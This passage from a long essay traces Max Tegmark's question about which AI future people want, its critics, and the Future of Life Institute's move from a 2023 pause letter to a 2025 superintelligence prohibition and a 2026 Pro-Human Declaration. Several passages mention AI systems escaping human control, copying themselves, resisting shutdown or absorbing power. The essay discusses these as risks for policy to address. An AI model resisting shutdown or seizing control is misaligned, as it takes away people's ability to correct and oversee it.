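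In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require all the leading American labs to assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. These laws would address the cause of the dilemma, because a lab loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf had a similar worry about Amodei, though he wanted more regulation and Sacks wanted less.

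Tegmark said only that people who don't know what they want are unlikely to get it, and none of this refutes him. But it shows that knowing what you want achieves little by itself. The signatories knew what they wanted in the short run, and still needed a government to change the terms on which their employers compete.

### How much time there is

To choose a future, people need to know how soon superintelligence might arrive, as well as what each choice would lead to. In 2017 Tegmark told Vice that some questions about superintelligence might take thirty years to answer, so people should start work if there was some chance of it arriving in thirty years. That is good advice, but it depends on a forecast. If superintelligence were a hundred years away, people could put the work off, but if it were two years away, they would have to act before they had the answers.

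Some forecasters now think the time is very short. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive, probably in 2027. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast for such an AI researcher gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

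If they are right, humanity won't get through Tegmark's seven questions in time, so it makes sense to want more time. The forecast has then changed the answer to "What should happen?", which it could not have done if people had stopped asking what will happen. But Tegmark's defenders can reply that the forecast in the update applies only "barring a substantial deliberate slowdown", and that his argument allows conditional forecasts.

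A related difficulty is that Tegmark wants people to do their thinking before the machines exist, when they may know least about their effects. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. He uses it to explain why laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have failed. Anthropic could see then that AI might one day help somebody make a biological weapon, but it was less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it.

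The dilemma is a bigger problem for rules than for aims. Someone can decide that humans should stay in charge without knowing how they might lose control, but a legislator who wants to require a test has to know what to test for. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Amodei writes that "no one can predict the future with complete confidence" but that people have to plan as well as they can anyway.

### Whether to pick a destination

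Anyone who picks one of Tegmark's scenarios for the next 10,000 years is choosing for a very large number of people who can't object. They may also be choosing badly, since many past visions of an ideal society included slavery.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a different target, "viatopia", a state of society from which people could go on to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It would keep the risk of catastrophe low, leave many options open, and give people with different moral views the time and freedom to work out what is best. MacAskill's proposal is not a reply to Tegmark, but it bears directly on his question because it suggests that people in this century should decide what to keep open and leave the final choice to those who know more.

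Tegmark could accept much of this. His objections to the gatekeeper and to the 1984 scenario show that he dislikes futures that close off others. Viatopia is also an answer to the question of what future people want, but for a nearer date. And people can't tell which options are worth keeping open without thinking about where they lead. Still, MacAskill's version requires much less agreement. Page and Musk could both accept a long delay before anybody decides whether machines should inherit the universe, if each thought he might win the argument.

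In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead supposes that everything has gone well and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines can do every useful task better than they can. Tegmark touches on this problem when he says that life under the benevolent dictator can feel meaningless. Bostrom examines it at length and finds that a good deal of value would survive, including pleasure and activities that people take up for their own sake. If he had found that even the best case was bleak, people would have had a reason not to pursue it, which is an argument for looking closely at possible futures before committing to any.

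Anthony raised the same worry with Tegmark in 2017, asking whether relying on superior machines would change humanity's sense of itself. Tegmark said that it would, but that religious people already live happily with the belief that a more intelligent being looks after them, and that humans should base their self-worth on relationships and experiences instead of on being the cleverest. Readers who find this consoling will rank the scenarios quite differently from those who find it sad, and postponing the question will not remove that difference.

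### Present harms

In *Prometheus Wired*, his review for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett complains that *Life 3.0* has more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". He compares Tegmark's case for taking superintelligence seriously to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous outcome outweighs all ordinary concerns. He also notes that wealthy industrialists, as well as engineers, are behind the movement for AI safety.

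The charge of neglect is only partly fair. According to Falk's review, Tegmark also writes in the book about software that courts used to predict reoffending, which a 2016 study found to be biased against African-Americans, and asks whether a defendant has a right to know why a machine convicted him. Tegmark told Anthony that some very short-term problems should come before the long-term challenges of superintelligence. He gave the example of Andreas Lubitz, the pilot who crashed an airliner into a mountain after telling the autopilot to descend to 100 metres. Tegmark said existing technology could have made the aircraft refuse the command and land itself.

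But Lubitz's autopilot is an engineering failure, and Impett is mainly concerned with ownership. Tegmark does want governments to redistribute the wealth that machines create. He says much less about why the companies that own the machines would allow this, and a reader could work through all twelve scenarios without thinking about it.

People who care most about present harms can ask Tegmark's question too. *The Stories We Govern By (2025)* compares the visions of AI held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development unrestrained; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities. DAIR's researchers say they "dare to imagine better futures" and want to create them with the communities concerned. Like Tegmark, they believe the future is open, and they regard AI as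 something people can reshape or reject. They would begin with the people AI already affects.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also reject a two-sided debate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

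Tegmark and these three researchers disagree about when the steering happens. Tegmark puts it before the machines exist, because he expects that it may be too late afterwards. If adoption sets the pace, much of the steering comes later, as hospitals, schools and courts decide how to use the machines. Many more people would then take part than Anthony feared, and they could correct some of their mistakes. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. If it does, and quickly, good decisions by these institutions will offer little protection, and Tegmark will have been right that the steering had to come before the machines.

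## How Tegmark and his institute came to answer the question, 2018 to 2026

When *Life 3.0* came out, Tegmark would not say which future he wanted. "I'm not claiming to have the answers to this, nor should I," he said on FLI's podcast, according to Davey's transcript. He hoped readers would discuss the question with friends at parties.

He did rule out giving up technology, for two reasons. He told Vice that stopping technology was "a suicide recipe", meaning that people who stop improving their technology will eventually die in an asteroid strike, a supervolcano or some other disaster. He also wrote in chapter 5 that enforcing a broad relinquishment of technology would take "a global totalitarian state", because any group that kept a powerful technology while others gave it up would gain enough wealth and power to take over.

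By October 2025 he was campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence. In between, he had given a quite different answer.

### Friendly AI

In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark said that AI, like a rocket, needs power, steering and a destination, a comparison he got from Tallinn, his co-founder at FLI. Tegmark called the destination "the elephant in the room" because almost nobody talked about it, and he then argued for one, according to Amara's transcript.

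Some of his colleagues wanted a superintelligence under human control, the "enslaved god" of his book. He objected that people may not be wise enough to hold so much power, that enslaving a superior mind may be wrong, and that the superintelligence might break out anyway. Other colleagues didn't mind if AIs drove humans extinct, as long as the AIs were worthy descendants. Tegmark asked how anyone would know that the descendants were not "unconscious zombies", and whether people who would rather not go extinct should have a say. He again dismissed a low-tech future as suicide. The remaining option was an AGI that is not enslaved but treats people well because its values match theirs, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "friendly AI".

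Tegmark thought friendly AI would spare people from having to agree. Some could live in a pious society with strict moral rules and others in something like a year-round Burning Man festival, because there would be enough resources to build every such society and let people choose. The idea is appealing, but people would still disagree over questions such as whether parents in the pious society may stop their children from leaving. Somebody would have to decide, and if the AI did, it would be ruling people much as the benevolent dictator does.

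His requests in the talk were more modest. He picked three of the 23 principles that came from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California and that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed: avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, reducing the inequality that AI causes, and investing much more in safety research. He supported a ban on such weapons and pointed out that biologists and chemists had campaigned successfully for bans on biological and chemical ones. So even in 2018 he favoured banning particular technologies, though he refused to give up technology in general.

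FLI meanwhile invited other people to describe futures they would like. In 2022 it ran a worldbuilding contest for plausible and hopeful accounts of the year 2045. Entries had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years by then, which ruled out societies that had decided against it. FLI's home page still lists a project on positive visions of the future, which FLI considers "in short supply", and another that helps religious groups express their hopes and concerns about AI. Most people in the world belong to a traditional religion, and few of them have probably seen the 2017 survey.

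### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which Tegmark helped to organise. More than 1,000 researchers signed it, according to *Max Tegmark*, an online profile of him. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The letter contains Tegmark's question in a changed form. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether they should automate even the fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. They also argued that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions. Their questions concern what should happen, as Tegmark had recommended, but the wording invites the answer no, whereas he had written the twelve scenarios to tempt readers toward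 several different futures.

A six-month pause commits its supporters to so little that someone who wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe can support one as easily as someone who never wants it. The letter still drew criticism from several sides, and the leading labs did not pause. Ng and LeCun opposed a pause because it would hold up useful research, while Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and several of her co-authors complained that the signatories worried about imaginary powerful minds and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing.

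On 22 October 2025, FLI released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public gives its strong support. A scientist who signed it stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

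The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's website now lists 134,015 signatures for the letter. The petition shows that people who agree on little else can agree on a prohibition, but like the 2017 survey, it can't show what the public thinks.

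FLI's second condition turned Tegmark's question into a legal test, since nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence until the public wanted it. Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder, complained in Hardin's announcement that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He added that FLI had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. FLI had polled 2,000 adults, all of them American. In the same announcement, Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option in the poll, including people who were unsure.

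The statement doesn't specify how much support would count as strong, or whose. In 2017 Tegmark presented a world with superintelligence and a world without it as options for readers to compare. Under the statement, superintelligence would instead be prohibited until those who want it have persuaded both the scientists and the public. That is a reasonable default if a mistake would be irreversible. But experts disagree about whether people could control such a machine at all, so the prohibition could last a very long time even if the optimists are right.

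The first condition also includes the word "controllably". A superintelligence under human control is the "enslaved god" that Tegmark argued against at TED. He preferred a friendly AI, which would be safe because of its values, whether or not anybody could overrule it. If the condition is read strictly, the prohibition would forbid that friendly AI, even though it would allow an enslaved god.

The meaning of "superintelligence" has also loosened. In *Life 3.0* it was general intelligence far beyond the human level. FLI's announcement defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A machine that was still worse than people at some things could meet that definition without even being AGI in Tegmark's sense. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* gives a stricter threshold, systems that outthink humans at nearly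 every cognitive task. Campaigners can tolerate this vagueness, but a legislator would need a precise definition, because the looser one would apply sooner and to more systems.

### The pro-human movement

In January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders in a New Orleans hotel. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that FLI released on 4 March. By late 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it.

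The signatories describe two paths. One is a "race to replace" humans, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. The other is to build "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that make people more capable. The signatories repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and want every powerful system to have an off switch. They would forbid AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. They also want labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

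The Declaration answers about half of the seven questions at the start of chapter 5. It says that there should be no superintelligence for now, that humans should go on existing, and that human control is "non-negotiable". The signatories describe those who would alter or replace humanity as "an influential fringe", which leaves little room for cyborgs and uploads. They also say that nobody should design an AI that deserves to be a legal person, which most people would take to exclude conscious machines. They only hint at what purpose civilisation should have, through the importance they give to family, friendship and faith. They take no position on whether to maximise happiness or minimise suffering, or on whether life should spread into the cosmos, which was the goal that respondents agreed on most in the poll Tegmark described at TED.

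None of the twelve scenarios matches the future the signatories want. The closest match would be an option Tegmark left out of the 2017 survey, a world in which governments forbid superintelligence and people otherwise carry on with better tools.

In its *New Poll* (2026), FLI also tested the principles on 1,004 likely US voters by showing them pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI and 10% were not sure. Voters compared two statements at a time rather than twelve futures, so anyone who wanted both fast development and humans in charge had to give up one. Still, the margin is so large that better wording would probably not reverse the result.

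FLI then turned to campaigning. Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) announced up to $8 million in advertising, already running in five states. On 15 September, more than 650 people attended FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) said the event was meant to convince Congress to work faster to curb AI's effects.

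The speakers agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards, but not on what they should be. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders, the left-wing senator, called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, and promised a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

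### Why he changed his answer

The main reason Tegmark gives is that research on control has fallen behind. Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025) quotes him calling it a "painful truth" that people are much closer to knowing how to build such machines than how to control them. In 2017 and 2018 he was optimistic on the condition that humanity won the race between the power of its technology and its wisdom in managing it. He can therefore say that he still holds to that condition but is less confident that humanity will meet it.

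He also thinks there is less time. At TED he reported that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades, whereas in its 2025 announcement FLI said that leading experts expected superintelligence in less than ten years. This forecast has changed his answer about what should happen, just as forecasts led others to call for a slowdown in 2026.

Another reason is that Tegmark thought the future with AI should be decided democratically. At an event at MIT in 2026, which Masters of Scale published as a podcast, he said he did not want "some dude in San Francisco who was never elected" to leave his three-year-old son a choice between becoming unemployable and having electrodes in his head. He was describing an essay in which, by Tegmark's account, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans will build their own replacement species and should merge with it. In 2017 Tegmark had not explained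 how the public's wishes would reach the people building AI, and a law would be one way.

Tegmark still asks, "What sort of future do we want?", but he now follows the question with an answer. At the same event he rejected a "superintelligent nanny" that would run everything and tell people what to do, because he saw the history of science as one of growing human power. That objection rules out the benevolent dictator and is hard to reconcile with the friendly AI of 2018, which would at least have to keep the peace among the societies it had built.

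Tegmark would require AI companies to pass outside tests before releasing a product, much as governments do with drug companies and sandwich shops. He expects such tests to change what companies build. A company that knew its model would fail if it understood advanced virology could leave virology out of the training data, and then no terrorist could talk the model into revealing it. Approved laboratories could buy a special version.

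Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist who shared the stage, also wanted guardrails but defended the nanny a little. He pointed to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which might spread unchecked because immune systems would not recognise them. It took 38 specialists from different fields to work out the danger. Esvelt doubted that people could spot the next threat of this kind without help from AI models that are capable in many fields. He was not asking for superintelligence, but if he is right, people will miss some warnings if AI is kept weak in dangerous subjects.

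In July 2026, Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why humans are not the ones in cages. He said this tendency was also why researchers from competing AI companies had written a letter asking for brakes in case they need to slow down. FLI's 13 November podcast with him was titled *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

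Tegmark's comparison with a species is compatible with FLI's talk of AI tools, because he uses it for machines smarter than people, which he did not regard as mere tools in 2017 either. The experts who disagree about existential risk are divided over whether AI is a tool or an agent. Tegmark and FLI treat this largely as a choice that people can still make, which is consistent with the argument of chapter 4. The choice may be hard to enforce, since a system that works unsupervised for a day is partly a tool and partly an agent. The Declaration's signatories would require an independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

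### Whether this is relinquishment

Tegmark's claim that stopping technology would be suicidal is consistent with the prohibition he now supports. People could still develop medicines, energy and ways to deflect asteroids, with a good deal of help from AI. At MIT he proposed making almost all technology open to everyone, with strict controls on the few things that are too risky. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell overstates his case, since the statement uses the word "prohibition" and makes public support a condition as well as safety. But he is right that it is far narrower than giving up technology.

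The claim that relinquishment would need a totalitarian state is more awkward for Tegmark. He argued that whoever kept the technology would overpower whoever gave it up, and this applies to superintelligence at least as well as to anything else. The state in his own "1984" scenario bans only certain kinds of AI research, yet he still gave it worldwide surveillance. One of his objections to the scenario was that nobody could change the state's rules. The 2025 statement avoids this problem by including conditions for lifting its prohibition, but these don't make the prohibition any easier to enforce in the meantime.

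Aguirre has the best reply. His study *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute features on its site, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. If so, a country that broke the agreement would lose control to its own machine, so it would have no reason to cheat and there would be less need to spy on everyone. This answers Tegmark's 2017 argument if governments believe it, but they may not. A system just short of superintelligence could also give its owner a great advantage, which would tempt every government to get as close to the limit as it could. Sanders and Bannon disagreed on much the same point at the Assembly. A treaty makes sense if superintelligence threatens both countries equally, while a quarantine makes sense if the main danger is that China gets it first.

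Tegmark is therefore more consistent than his slogans suggest. He opposed giving up technology in general and still does. But in 2017 he also argued that bans on powerful technologies are very hard to enforce, so he needs Aguirre's reply, or something like it, to explain why superintelligence is an exception.

### Whether "pro-human" makes new camps

The pro-human movement has overcome one division, between left and right. The Declaration has the support of both the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The unions added their own statement, refusing to accept that AI adoption is inevitable. Their position applies Tegmark's reasoning to the workplace, where he had said much less about who would steer AI.

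FLI's organisers deliberately left Altman and Musk out of the New Orleans meeting and invited unions, religious groups and civil-society organisations instead, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants and had argued the human side against Page in Napa. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition for the Declaration, now names him as one of the billionaires "racing to see who can conquer AI first". The new division is not quite between the industry and everyone else, because Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed the Declaration.

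There are good reasons to leave out people whom the rules would restrain, but the name "pro-human" is harder to defend. The website of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations that Aguirre co-founded, opens with "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." A few people do welcome a future without humans, as Page seemed to, but many opponents of a prohibition want superintelligence because they expect it to cure their relatives' diseases. The name implies that they are against humanity, which hardly any of them are. Tegmark thought many of the "pseudo-controversies" in chapter 1 arose in the same way, from attributing to people beliefs they don't hold.

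The campaign also relies on fear, although Tegmark had once expected hope to unite people better than fear would. In the March announcement, Aguirre called the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". Judging by the Assembly, Tegmark was partly wrong, since a shared threat brought together people whom no shared vision had. But they agreed mainly on what to prevent, and they wanted incompatible things on China.

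Two days after the November midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) wrote in *Statement* on FLI's behalf, under the headline "The pro-human movement is winning". FLI still gives its mission as steering technology towards "benefiting life", but by December its home page opened with a new slogan, "Fighting for a human future." Page counted digital minds as life, so he could have accepted the mission, but not the slogan.
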